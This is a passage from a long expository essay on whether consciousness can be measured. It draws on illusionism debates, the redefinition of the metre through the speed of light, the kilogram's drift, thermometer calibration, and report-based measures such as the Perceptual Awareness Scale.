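On this view, there may also be cases where no sharp fact settles whether an animal is in pain. Biologists can know how a virus reproduces and still disagree about whether it is alive, and they don't expect a better microscope to settle the question. Similarly, a fish might have some of the capacities that go with pain in people and lack others. Researchers could measure each capacity, but whether the fish was "really" in pain might then depend on how we chose to use the word.

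*Consciousness semanticism* (2022) summarises a more formal argument by Jacy Reese Anthis. Anthis argues that common definitions of consciousness are imprecise, but people use the word as if it named a precise property, and concludes that no such property exists. Anthis doesn't deny that we can refer to our own minds. But Nagel could answer that either there is something it is like to be a bat or there isn't, even if we have trouble defining what we mean. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who believes that experience is more than a collection of capacities.

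### Is a seeming already an experience?

Many philosophers think illusionism refutes itself. Maung (2023), in *The Paradox of Phenomenal Judgement and the Case Against Illusionism*, quotes William Seager's version of the objection, which amounts to this:

1. If consciousness is an illusion, it only seems to exist.
2. Whenever something seems to exist, the seeming is itself a conscious state.
3. So consciousness exists.

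A straight stick half under water looks bent without being bent, but its looking bent is already an experience.

Illusionists reject the second step. As Dennett points out, "seems" doesn't always describe an experience. When it seems incredible that a glass of water contains more molecules than there are stars in the observable universe, we are making a judgment, which needn't involve any particular sensation. Frankish says that when coffee seems to have a private quality, the drinker's brain represents her state as having one. This representation is a physical state with certain causes and effects, and it needs no feel of its own. He leaves open whether she simply judges that the quality is there or first forms an inaccurate inner representation of it. Kammerer (2019), in *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?*, calls an illusion of the second kind "rich".

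This reply answers the charge of self-contradiction, since the second step assumes what illusionists deny. But illusionists still have to explain how a state without any feel could represent a feel so vividly, and Frankish accepts that this is a major challenge.

Maung objects that explaining a belief doesn't make it false. We could know exactly why a woman believes her keys are in her bag, and the keys might still be there. Maung also argues that experience can occur without any judgment about it, as in a newborn baby, and that judgment can occur without experience. After damage to the visual cortex, some people can correctly judge what is in front of them but say they have no visual experience. This condition, known as blindsight, suggests that seeing involves more than judging.

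Blindsight is a problem only for the crudest versions of illusionism. Frankish says the illusion depends on a complex array of sensory states and the reactions they trigger, and a person with blindsight may lack much of this array. He could also say that a baby in pain has the sensory state and its effects but not the illusion. Anyone who thinks the baby's pain also has a feel will think this account leaves out the pain.

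The point about the keys is harder to answer, because illusionists have only removed a reason for believing in qualia. Maung accepts that this raises a real problem about what justifies our beliefs about experience, and appeals to "acquaintance", a direct relation between a person and her experience. Frankish objects that acquaintance would make no difference to what anyone thought or said. To think about an experience, we have to represent it, and representations can be wrong.

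Chandaria and colleagues still reported the objection about seeming as the critics' case in 2026, but much of the recent argument is about definitions. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, defines consciousness by examples. Dreams and vivid emotions count, and the release of growth hormone doesn't. This definition doesn't require experience to be private or inexplicable, so he thinks even sceptics should accept that consciousness exists. Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, replies that such definitions are "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded", because the resulting concept still carries the assumptions that illusionists reject.

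Some critics argue instead that experience is too obvious to deny. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) rejects this appeal to obviousness. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, grants that the intuition is powerful but thinks we should distrust it for now and see whether illusionist research succeeds. Kammerer (2019), in *The illusion of conscious experience*, argues that illusionists should be able to explain why most people find their view absurd, and that arguably none of their existing theories can.

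## Does the comparison with the speed of light hold?

Someone can accept that experience is real and still think it a mistake to try to measure it. Physicists no longer measure the speed of light, because a definition fixes its value and they use that value to measure other things. Perhaps consciousness has a similar place in our knowledge:

1. No experiment can change the value of the speed of light, because physicists measure lengths from it.
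2. Every measurement starts from somebody's experience, so consciousness is also something that we measure from.
3. So nobody can measure consciousness, and there is no point in questioning it.

Gamez makes the comparison with an older standard, the platinum-iridium metre bar, and writes that "when this bar expanded, everything else contracted". His conclusion is more modest than (3), since he thinks researchers can measure experience once they have assumed a conscious reference system. The comparison with light sounds more persuasive because the speed of light, unlike the length of a metal bar, is a constant of nature, but how far it supports (3) depends on what physicists fixed and why they could fix it.

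### How physicists stopped measuring the speed of light

The speed of a wave is its frequency multiplied by its wavelength, so measuring both for the same beam gives its speed. For a long time no beam suited both measurements. In 1958 the physicist K. D. Froome measured the speed of light using microwaves with a frequency of 72 gigahertz. *Speed of Light From Direct Frequency and Wavelength Measurements*, a history from the American standards institute NIST, explains that the frequency was easy to measure, but the wavelength of about four millimetres was too long to measure precisely. Physicists could measure the wavelength of visible light accurately, but not its frequency.

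In 1972 a team led by Kenneth Evenson in Boulder, Colorado, got round this with an infrared laser. Starting from the microwaves of an atomic clock, they produced higher and higher frequencies, each tied to the one before, until they reached one they could compare with the laser's. They then multiplied the laser's frequency by its wavelength in metres to get the speed of light. The metre was then defined as 1,650,763.73 wavelengths of the orange light from a krypton lamp. Science News' *A New Figure for the Cosmic Speed Limit* (1972) reported the result as 299,792.4562 kilometres per second. The uncertainty was nearly a hundred times smaller than before.

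Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the krypton lamp. Its light covers a narrow, slightly lopsided band of wavelengths, and the answer depended on which point in the band counted as *the* wavelength. *Piecdziesiata rocznica precyzyjnego wyznaczenia predkosci swiatla*, an anniversary note from Poland's metrology office, GUM, gives the team's two results as 299,792,456.2 metres per second for one reference point and 299,792,458.7 for another. The difference of 2.5 metres per second came entirely from the choice of reference point. Physicists now knew the speed of light about as precisely as they knew the metre, so they needed a better definition of the metre before they could measure the speed more precisely.

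The General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body that decides on metric units, therefore used the speed of light to define the metre. CGPM (1983) defined it as the distance that light travels through a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, based on the speed of 299,792,458 metres per second that the Conference had recommended in 1975. The Conference noted that independent measurements of the speed agreed, and that even the best laboratories could reproduce the krypton metre only to within four parts in a billion. The new metre matched the old one within that margin, so existing rulers did not need to change. Evenson had predicted in *Laser Frequency Measurements and the Redefinition of the Meter* that measuring the speed of light, after more than 300 years, "may be a thing of the past".

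Laboratories can still do the experiment, but they describe the result differently. In *The Continuity of the Meter*, Jennings, Drullinger and colleagues (1987) multiplied the frequency of a red laser (473,612,214.830 megahertz) by its wavelength as measured against krypton light (632.9913994 nanometres) and got 299,792,458.6 metres per second. Under the old definition of the metre, this is a measurement of the speed of light. The new definition fixes that speed at exactly 299,792,458 metres per second, so the same result suggests that the krypton metre was too short by about two parts in a billion, which is within its known uncertainty.

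Suppose a laboratory measures the speed of light today and gets 299,792,459 metres per second, which is about 3.3 parts in a billion above the defined value of 299,792,458. If its clock is right and the apparatus has no other fault, the laboratory's metre is about 3.3 nanometres too short, and it should correct its ruler. The staff have learned something from nature, as Evenson's team did in 1972, but it is a fact about their ruler.

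The first premise of the argument is true, but only because physicists had already measured the speed of light extremely well. They fixed its value when the metre had become less certain than the speed of light. This is a poor model for consciousness, which nobody has ever been able to measure.

### What the definition leaves open

The definition sets the number we use for the speed of light. If the conference had chosen 300,000,000, the metre would be about 0.07% shorter, and light would travel just as it does now. BIPM, the bureau that looks after the metric system, notes that the definition was later reworded to make clear that it depends on the "fixed numerical value" of the speed.

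The definition doesn't settle whether light always travels at the same speed, which experiments have tested thoroughly. One participant in an online discussion, *Isn't the speed of light tautologically 299792458 m/s?*, overlooks this distinction and argues that the claim that the speed of light is constant is "religion" rather than science, because no experiment could now disprove it.

Albert Einstein assumed in 1905 that the speed of light in empty space doesn't depend on how its source is moving. This is the light postulate of special relativity, and it could have turned out false. A ball thrown forwards from a moving train goes faster than one thrown from the platform, and light might have behaved the same way. A star orbiting another would then send out faster light while approaching us than while moving away. Over a long journey the faster light would overtake the slower light, and astronomers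 would sometimes see the star in several places at once. Willem de Sitter pointed out in 1913 that they don't see this. Kenneth Brecher repeated the test in 1977 with pulsing X-ray stars and found that light gains less than about two billionths of its source's speed.

Experiments have also tested whether the speed depends on direction or colour. In 2015 physicists compared two chilled sapphire resonators on a turntable and found no difference between directions down to about one part in 10¹⁸. Jennings and colleagues compared their result for red light with the accepted value for infrared. The two differed by about two parts in a billion, which is less than the krypton metre's uncertainty of four parts in a billion.

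The definition of the metre depends on these results, so they don't follow from it. The 1983 resolution refers to "light" without specifying a source, direction or colour. If red light were faster than infrared, a metre made with a red laser would be longer than one made with an infrared laser. Anyone could discover this by measuring the same rod with both, and the conference would have to choose between them or find another standard. UNLV's *The Fizeau experiment and the vacuum light speed explicated*, a university teaching page, explains that this definition was chosen because nature has a speed that never varies but no large object with an unvarying length.

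Science News points out that the 1972 experiment measured light's average speed on a trip to a reflecting surface and back. To measure its speed in one direction, from A to B, physicists need a clock at each end, and they need to know that the clocks agree. If they synchronise the clocks by sending light between them, they have to assume how long the light takes, which is what they wanted to find out.

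Suppose that light leaves A at noon, bounces off a mirror at B and returns two seconds later. Einstein's rule is that it reached B after one second. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought this was a convention, and that any moment between departure and return could be chosen instead. If the round trip takes time *T*, the light reaches B after *εT*, where *ε* can be any number between 0 and 1. The outward speed is then *c*/(2*ε*) and the return speed *c*/(2(1 − *ε*)). With *ε* = ¼, light goes out at twice the usual speed and comes back at two-thirds of it, and every round trip still takes the same time.

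David Malament replied in 1977 with a proof that Einstein's choice of *ε* = ½ gives the only nontrivial definition of "at the same time" that uses just an unaccelerated observer's path through space and time, and the facts about which events can influence which. Critics have questioned his conditions for an acceptable definition, such as that it should look the same if time ran backwards. So one can still argue that the one-way speed of light is a convention.

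The one-way speed of light looks like a better comparison for people who think experience is hidden, but it fits Dennett's view more closely than the view that experience is real and out of reach. Kleiner's Anna and Ben could agree about which shade of grey lay between the other two and never discover whether the darkest looked the same to both, much as physicists can time light's round trip but not half of it. But Reichenbach concluded that there is no fact about the one-way speed apart from our choice. If the comparison held, there would also be no fact about whether Anna's darkest grey looks like Ben's.

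### Could anyone measure the metre bar?

The metre is now defined by the speed of light, but it was once defined by a metal bar in Paris, which philosophers have argued about for decades. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we can neither say nor deny that this standard metre is a metre long. He added that this doesn't make the bar extraordinary, and only marks its special role in measuring with a metre rule.

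Saul Kripke thought that this *would* be an extraordinary property for a stick to have. If the bar is 39.37 inches long, he asked, why isn't it a metre long? His own account, which Salmon (1988), in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

1. Someone points to the bar and decides that "one metre" will name the length that it has at that moment.
2. From then on the phrase names that length, whatever happens to the bar.
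3. The bar could have been hotter at that moment, and therefore longer than a metre. So it is a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, that the bar was a metre long.
4. But the person who made the decision knows this fact without measuring anything. So it is also *a priori*, or knowable without investigation.

Philosophers had usually assumed that whatever we can know without investigation is necessarily true, so a contingent *a priori* truth was a surprising discovery. Salmon accepts the third step and rejects the fourth. Someone who had heard of the bar but never seen it could define "metre" in the same way without knowing how long a metre was. To know that the bar has that length, she would have to look at it or be told. Salmon (2020) says in *Naming and Non-necessity* that Kripke later answered such doubts with a more sophisticated example.

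Other philosophers have defended Wittgenstein. *On the Measurability of Measurement Standards* (Maguire and Maguire, 2018) describes W. J. Pollock's argument that measuring something is just comparing it with an arbitrarily chosen standard. Asking how many metres long the bar is while it is the standard would mean comparing the bar with itself. Wittgenstein gives the example of a man who says he knows how tall he is and puts his hand on top of his head to prove it.

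Maguire and Maguire agree that measurement is comparison, but they think Pollock is wrong to treat the choice of standard as arbitrary. They imagine a dictator who decrees that the length of his beard is the new unit. Bridges would collapse and ships would sink, because builders who relied on the beard would make bad predictions about which parts would fit together. The makers of the metre bar chose a hard alloy, gave it a shape that limited bending, and specified the temperature at which to use it, all to keep its length stable. If people later find a more stable standard, they can use it to measure the old one.

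Müller (2023), in *The weight of Wittgenstein's standard metre*, makes a similar point by imagining an accident. Suppose the bar falls off a table, bends and becomes 0.1% shorter. On a strict reading of the definition, the bar's length has not changed and the rest of the universe has grown. London is now several kilometres further from New York, and sound travels faster. No metrologist would have accepted this conclusion. Metrologists had made copies of the bar for comparison, and the comparisons later showed that the official bar had shrunk by half a micrometre. Müller concludes that the whole network of bars and procedures played the role that philosophers assign to one bar.

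Müller also doubts that Wittgenstein meant to assert the remark about the metre, since he uses it only to illustrate a point about language. The introduction to *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein* (Gustafsson, Kuusela and Mácha 2024) notes that Wittgenstein and Kripke used the example for quite different purposes. *Systems of Measurement* (2005) argues that Kripke is strictly right, but that the metric system is relative in something like the way Wittgenstein seems to have thought.

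While the metre bar was the standard of length, "the bar is one metre long" was useless as a report of a measurement, because it meant only that the bar was as long as itself. But nothing about the bar's length was hidden, and nobody had to keep using the bar as the standard.

### The kilogram that seemed to lose weight

The kilogram depended on a metal object for longer than the metre did. Until 2019 it was the mass of a platinum-iridium cylinder kept in a vault near Paris. Maguire and Maguire report that when metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies in 1988, it had become lighter than the copies at a rate of about 0.5 parts per billion a year. At that rate, the difference would reach about 50 micrograms in a century.

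By definition the cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram, so strictly speaking the copies had become heavier. Metrologists concluded instead that the cylinder was unstable. It is simpler to suppose that one object has changed than that many objects in different countries have all changed together. But the comparison alone couldn't prove this. If the cylinder and its copies had all lost mass at the same rate, weighing them against one another would not have shown the loss.

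The drift was one of the main reasons for abandoning the cylinder. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, just as the metre is defined by the speed of light. So metrologists found a fault in a standard while it was still exact by definition, and then replaced it.

### A reference case for experience

Gamez proposes that researchers treat the normally functioning adult human brain as their standard for consciousness, much as a platinum bar was once the standard for the metre. The table compares this proposal with the definition of the speed of light.

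| | Speed of light | Experience in healthy adults |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier measurements | More than 300 years of them, in units that didn't depend on light | None that didn't already rely on reports or similar behaviour |
| What the choice fixes | A number, and through it the length of the metre | That experience is present, with no number and no unit |
| Evidence of stability | Tests with different sources, directions and colours | Agreement among reports, behaviour and brain recordings |
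| What researchers then calibrate | Rulers and lasers | Brain indices and other indicators |
| Reasons to revise | A more stable standard, or a failure of constancy | Conflict among the indicators, or a better theory |

The resemblance is closest in the fourth row. Casarotto and colleagues chose their cut-off of 0.31 using people who could say whether they had been conscious, much as a workshop uses a standard bar. Asking in the same study whether those people were ever conscious would have been pointless. Researchers have to start from some case, and the history of the metre shows that a provisional starting point can lead to very good measurements.

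The copies of the metre bar also suggest that a good reference case is one that can be compared with others. If researchers relied on one volunteer and her reports suddenly changed, they couldn't tell whether her experience had changed or just the way she described it. Gamez's reference case is a whole class of people, so researchers can compare one person's reports with another's. He notes that they can also check each person's reports for consistency, though he thinks there is no ultimate way to establish that the reports are correct. As with the kilogram, if everyone's reports were wrong in the same way, comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

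The largest difference is that light travels at 299,792,458 metres per second by definition, because we chose the length of the metre to make it so, whereas "healthy adults have experiences" is a claim that could be false. If everybody except the experimenter were a zombie, it would be false, and no choice of words would make it true. Gamez rightly calls it an assumption, though the name "platinum standard" makes it sound more like a definition.

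Kripke's account suggests a real definition. I could use "experience" to name whatever I have when I see red or feel pain. I would then know, without investigation, that I have experiences. Salmon's objection doesn't seem to matter here, because I am like someone who has the bar in front of her. But the definition doesn't settle whether *you* have experiences, just as defining the metre from one bar doesn't settle the length of any other. I could instead use the word for whatever lies behind other people's reports. It would then be true by definition that they have experiences, provided something lies behind the reports. But I would be like someone who has never seen the bar. What lies behind the reports might be only a brain process with no feel at all, so this definition doesn't remove the problem of other minds either.

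The comparison supports the practice of fixing a reference case, but not the claim that consciousness can't be measured. People compared the metre bar's length with other lengths. Physicists measured the speed of light to nine figures before they fixed it, and could measure it again if they adopted a different metre. Standards also remain open to question, since metrologists replaced the bar with a krypton lamp in 1960 and replaced the lamp in 1983.

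Consciousness may be a deeper starting point than any of these. Metrologists could replace the metre bar because they had other standards, but perhaps nobody can step outside experience to measure it. That would be a reason to think consciousness is unlike the speed of light. The point is also a version of Tallis's argument about who does the measuring, which leaves open whether one person can measure another's experience.

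### Borrowing relativity instead

A more ambitious comparison starts from the fact that most speeds depend on who is measuring. A passenger on a smooth train can say that she is at rest and the platform is moving, while somebody on the platform can say the opposite. Both are right, because a train has a speed only relative to something else. Lahav and Neemeh (2022), in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness*, propose that experience is relative in the same way. On their account, a system has experience relative to its own point of view, or "cognitive frame of reference", while an observer in any outside frame finds only neurons and behaviour. They argue that dualists and illusionists both wrongly assume that the question of whether a system has experience must have the same answer for every observer.

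Their model is Einstein's comparison of gravity with acceleration. A skydiver who lets go of a ball sees it float beside her (ignoring air resistance), and so does an astronaut drifting in deep space. Einstein reasoned that if no experiment in their surroundings can distinguish the two situations, the same laws hold in both, and what happens in one will happen in the other. From this he predicted that gravity would shift light towards red, and experimenters later confirmed this.

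In a shortened version of their paper, Lahav and Neemeh (2025) apply this reasoning to a woman called Alice and an artificial system called ALICE:

1. Experience is part of physics, in a broad sense that allows for elements physicists haven't yet discovered.
2. ALICE has the same memories, representations and internal dynamics as Alice, and makes the same judgments about its own experience.
3. Alice and ALICE therefore agree about the result of every measurement that either can make, including measurements of their own internal states.
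4. Observers who agree about every measurement are subject to the same physical laws.
5. Alice has experiences. So ALICE has them too, and isn't a zombie.

If this is right, experience only seems private. An outsider would have to enter Alice's frame of reference to observe it. According to SciTechDaily, Bob could do this if his neural activity were made to have the same dynamics as Alice's, and he would then have exactly her experience.

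The main objection is that the third step doesn't cover enough. Lahav and Neemeh say they begin with public measurements of reports and of the brain states or other representations behind them. By definition, a zombie would match a conscious person on all these measurements. To conclude that ALICE also has experiences, we need to know that experience can't differ while the measurements stay the same. The argument was supposed to show this, but counting experience as part of physics doesn't establish it. If the broad sense of "physics" includes undiscovered elements of experience, ALICE might lack them. If it doesn't, the first step already rules out Chalmers's view.

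Einstein's equivalence also holds only for measurements that the skydiver and the astronaut make close to themselves. If they look out, only the skydiver sees the Earth rushing towards her. Likewise, an engineer who opened up Alice and ALICE would find cells in one and chips in the other. Lahav and Neemeh have to assume that this difference doesn't matter to experience, as computational functionalists believe. People who believe that only living bodies can be conscious would disagree, and relativity doesn't settle who is right.

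Even if the argument succeeds, it weakens Chalmers's position less than Lahav and Neemeh suggest. They say that zombies conflict with the laws of nature, but acknowledge that this doesn't make zombies logically impossible. Chalmers claims only that zombies are logically possible, and he has argued that an artificial system organised like a brain would have the same experiences as the brain.

The comparison with trains also fails where it would most help with measurement, in working out what another observer would find. If a train moves at 20 metres per second and a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second, someone on the platform measures the passenger's speed as 21 metres per second. She can subtract 20 to find what an observer on the train would measure, without boarding it. Bob can't calculate how red looks to Alice in this way. He has to make his brain work like hers, and even then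 he would need a reason to believe that he had her experience and not merely her brain dynamics.

Lahav and Neemeh also start from an assumption. They admit that they can't prove Alice is conscious, and say only that illusionists no longer have a good reason to doubt it. Their theory is meant to dispense with any privileged point of view, but they still begin, as Gamez does, with a human whom everyone agrees to count as conscious.

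## Can a measure of consciousness be checked?

Researchers accepted other signs of experience, such as bets and brain indices, largely because they agreed with volunteers' reports. A researcher who doubts a report therefore seems to have nothing independent to check it against, whereas metrologists discovered the drift in the old kilogram by weighing it against its copies.

A measure can be invalid, meaning that it measures the wrong thing, or it can be poorly calibrated. Bathroom scales are an invalid measure of height because they measure weight, even though heavy people tend to be tall. Scales that always read two kilograms too high do measure weight, but they need calibrating. People managed to build good thermometers without another source for the true temperature, even though finding either fault seems to require one.

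### How thermometers improved on touch

To read a temperature from a column of mercury, we need to know how much mercury expands as it warms, but to find that out, we need to measure temperature. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) describes a very similar problem in psychology, where researchers ask whether a test measures the trait they have in mind. *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* (Michel, 2019) argues that consciousness researchers also face the coordination problem and shouldn't overlook it.

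The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how people got round the problem by starting with touch. The fluid in early thermoscopes, tubes without a numbered scale, rose in things that felt hot and fell in things that felt cold. This was a reason to trust thermoscopes a little, since touch is usually right about large differences in temperature.

Touch is sometimes wrong, though, and people could show this without a better instrument. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. It can't be both, so touch is wrong here. A thermoscope doesn't give conflicting readings in this way. It was therefore as good as touch where touch seemed reliable, and better where touch was clearly unreliable.

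To put numbers on the tube, people needed events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the freezing and boiling of water. They couldn't prove in advance that these points were fixed, but they could see that the fluid rose to nearly the same mark whenever water boiled, and they could investigate the exceptions. They found that the mark depended on air pressure, and that water without dissolved air could get much hotter than usual before it boiled. Instrument makers therefore began to specify the pressure and to hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. People had used crude thermometers to find the faults in the fixed points, and correcting those faults allowed them to make better thermometers.

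A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at both fixed points and still differ by several degrees halfway between them. Jean-André De Luc and, later, Henri Victor Regnault did long and tedious work comparing such instruments. According to Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, the questions included whether old Languedoc wine was a better filling than brandy, and whether Swedish glass was better than green glass. Regnault mainly tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another, which he could check without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass failed this test at high temperatures, but air thermometers passed it even when he varied the density of the air.

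Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration". People use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

### Did the volunteer see it?

In a typical experiment that Michel describes, a shape flashes on a screen and a mask quickly covers it. The volunteer presses one button to say whether the shape was a square or a diamond, then another to say whether she saw it or guessed. She repeats this about two thousand times. The researchers can mark her first answer right or wrong, but not her second, because it is a report about her own mind.

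They usually score performance with *d′*, the measure from the masking experiment. It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every trial produces a signal in the observer's visual system, even when the screen stays blank. The signal's strength varies at random. Its values on blank trials form one bell curve, and its values on trials with a stimulus form another, centered on a higher value. The observer says "yes" whenever the signal is stronger than a criterion she has set. *d′* is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations.

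Suppose that a volunteer says "yes" to 84% of the flashes and 16% of the blanks. On a bell curve, 0.84 corresponds to a point about 0.99 standard deviations above the middle, and 0.16 to a point equally far below it. So

*d′* = *z*(0.84) − *z*(0.16) ≈ 0.99 − (−0.99) ≈ 2.0.

A more cautious volunteer might say "yes" to only 50% of the flashes and 2.3% of the blanks. Her *d′* is 0 − (−2.0), which is also 2.0. She can tell flashes from blanks just as well, but she needs a stronger signal before she will say "yes". Psychologists measure this caution as

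*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *H* and *F* are again the rates of correct and false "yes" responses. The value of *c* is 0 for the first volunteer and about 1 for the second.

Researchers often compare the volunteer's answers with her reports to judge whether she was conscious of the shapes. The *zero-correlation criterion* applies to the whole experiment. If she is right more often when she says "seen" than when she says "guessed", her reports must depend on some of the same information as her answers, and researchers conclude that she was conscious of at least some of the shapes. If there is no correlation, she apparently could not tell when she was perceiving anything.

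The *guessing criterion* applies only to trials where she says she guessed. If she is right on 65 out of 100 such trials, when chance would give about 50, researchers conclude that she perceived some of the shapes unconsciously. But that conclusion depends on what she counts as a guess. A cautious volunteer who had a faint impression of a corner might still press "guessed", and would then seem to have perceived it unconsciously.

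The same doubt affects blindsight, the most famous evidence for unconscious perception. People with this condition say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Schwitzgebel reports in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* that when an experimenter flashes an X or an O there and makes them guess which it was, they are right up to 90% of the time on some tasks. These patients count as consciously seeing the letters if performance is the measure of consciousness, but not if their reports are.

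Most researchers accept the patients' reports. Block adds in *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity* that the patients bet poorly on their own guesses because they have no idea which ones are right. The philosopher Ian Phillips instead thinks that blindsight is poor but conscious vision, and that the patients say "no" because they have become very cautious about saying "yes".

### A scale that volunteers designed

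The Perceptual Awareness Scale is an attempt to get better reports by giving people more than two choices. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, describe how Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard created it. They briefly showed volunteers masked geometric figures and let them invent their own scale for how clearly they saw each figure's shape, colour and position. Some volunteers started with six points but found that they couldn't tell them all apart. In the end, all of them used four:

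- No experience: not even a faint feeling that something appeared.
- Brief glimpse: something was there, but the volunteer has no idea what.
- Almost clear experience: the image was blurry, but the volunteer has some idea what it was.
- Clear experience: the volunteer saw the whole figure without difficulty.

When volunteers could answer only "seen" or "not seen", they did much better than chance with figures they called unseen. On a four-point scale, those who chose "no experience" did no better than chance. Much of what had looked like unconscious perception seems to have been glimpses. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, then used the scale with a blindsight patient, GR, and concluded that she had degraded conscious vision in the area where she reported seeing nothing.

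Most critics of the scale had questioned whether people use it accurately, but Michel questions its validity. Someone looking at a mountain through fog sees it unclearly, but she may still be fully conscious of what she sees. Clarity belongs to the *content* of her experience, meaning what it presents to her, and may vary independently of how conscious she is of that content. Michel compares confusing the two to thinking that the experience of seeing a green tree must itself be green.

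Defenders have pointed out that people who give higher ratings also identify the figures better. But Michel says we would expect this anyway, because a clearer image is easier to identify. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the ratings measure consciousness.

The answer affects where researchers look for consciousness in the brain. People's ratings on the scale correlate with an electrical signal at the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, and many researchers have concluded that the signal marks the start of conscious vision. If Michel is right, this signal may only mark when the brain forms an image, whether clear or unclear. The image might become conscious later, with another signal that peaks at around 300 milliseconds and involves the front of the brain.

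Overgaard and Sandberg reply that Michel's objection makes sense only if one accepts something like a higher-order theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when the brain represents it in a further state. They would describe seeing the mountain as an experience that is rich in some respects, such as position and steadiness, and poor in others, such as detail. They also point to an experiment in which volunteers rated visibility on a 21-point scale. The later brain signal was absent for every rating of 10 or below, yet volunteers still used different ratings in that range. If the later signal marked the start of consciousness, the volunteers would have been reporting differences between things they weren't conscious of.

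This is good evidence against the later signal, but it doesn't refute the distinction between clarity and consciousness. Overgaard and Sandberg's strongest argument for the scale is that volunteers say it captures how clearly they experience things, and Michel could agree with the volunteers.

Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues reply more generally, in *No validity without a theory*, that we can judge a measure's validity only within a theory of what it is supposed to measure. The scale's creators assumed that the contents of consciousness come in degrees and that clarity reflects these degrees. On that theory, a scale of clarity is what researchers need. Michel relies on a different theory without saying which, so he is objecting to the creators' theory rather than their scale.

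They are right that Michel still has to supply a theory. But if validity depended only on the theory behind a measure, it would be too easy to achieve. Someone who believed that consciousness *is* a fast heartbeat could call a pulse monitor a valid measure of it. To test whether that theory was true, we would still need a measure that didn't assume it, which is the coordination problem again. With temperature, people made progress because De Luc and Regnault could compare instruments before anyone had a settled theory of heat.

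### Can rewards change what people report?

In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the old problem of caution also affects the scale. They asked 26 volunteers to look for a square in a rapid stream of textures and rate each trial on the four-point scale. In some blocks of trials, volunteers heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money whenever they missed a square. In others, they received the same penalty for reporting a square that wasn't there. The researchers told them to base their responses only on what they experienced.

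The penalties had a large effect. With any rating above "no experience" counted as a "yes", the volunteers' average *c* was −0.59 when misses were heavily penalized and 0.60 when false alarms were. Their *d′* changed much less, from 1.29 to 1.59. Ratings shifted at every point of the scale.

Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, object that punishment can spoil almost any psychological test. If researchers fined people for describing themselves as outgoing, fewer people would score as extraverts on a personality test. They also deny that anyone claimed the scale was immune to such effects. They criticise an instruction to choose "no experience" only when "100% convinced" that no square appeared, because it makes people report how sure they are rather than what they experience.

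Fahrenfort and colleagues answer in *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025) that similar shifts occur without punishment, for example when squares become more common. They add that admitting a fault doesn't remove it. The complaint about confidence also applies to the original scale. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* reprints the scale's wording, in which people who choose "no experience" regard their answers as "mere guesses" and those who choose "clear experience" have "no doubt" about theirs.

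The fines were probably more extreme than anything in ordinary research, so we can't tell from the experiment how large the problem usually is. It does show that people who are trying to report their experience can change their reports for other reasons. This conclusion assumes that the fines didn't change the experience itself. The small change in *d′* supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Fahrenfort and colleagues also cite a poll at a consciousness conference, in which about two-thirds of the researchers thought that shifts of this kind don't involve changes in conscious perception. A poll is weaker evidence than the direct check we can make when we suspect that a radiator has affected a thermometer.

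### Is there anything to check reports against?

Elizabeth Irvine, a philosopher of science, thinks that the difficulty is more basic. Michel reconstructs her argument like this:

1. To calibrate a procedure by comparison, researchers need another valid way of detecting the same thing.
2. Researchers say that reports are the only valid way of detecting consciousness. Blindsight persuaded many of them that performance isn't.
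3. So they have nothing to compare reports with, and preferring one kind of report to another is arbitrary.

Brain scans don't obviously solve this problem. Block describes a patient, GK, who could identify a single object on either side but said he couldn't see the one on his left when there was another on his right. When researchers showed him a face on the left under these conditions, the brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing one. People who report seeing a face also have activity in frontal and parietal areas, which lets them think and talk about it. GK may have experienced the face without knowing it, but to conclude this from his scan, we first have to decide whether the frontal and parietal activity is part of the experience or only part of the report, which is what we wanted to learn from the scan.

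Another way to calibrate an instrument is to study how it works. Physicists improved atomic clocks by working out how magnetic fields and collisions between atoms would disturb them, then correcting for these effects. Researchers could try the same with introspection, the process by which people find out about their own minds, though Schwitzgebel calls it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti". Irvine accepts this approach as a possibility but expects it to be very hard, because memory, association and many other things may influence a report, in ways that differ from person to person.

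Michel answers Irvine with the history of the thermometer. People calibrated thermoscopes against touch, which they knew to be unreliable, so researchers don't need a perfect measure to get started. He proposes two principles, both of which allow exceptions:

1. The better someone sees something, the more likely she is to be conscious of it.
2. People can usually tell whether they are conscious of something.

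The first principle gives us some reason to trust *d′*. If a large picture of a squirrel repeatedly appears on a blank screen for three seconds, and a woman presses the button every time, we can safely say that she sees it. Reports that agree with *d′* in easy cases like this deserve some trust too. The second principle suggests that *d′* is misleading in blindsight, since the patients say they see nothing. A procedure based on reports can therefore match *d′* where *d′* is trustworthy and improve on it where it isn't, much as thermoscopes improved on touch.

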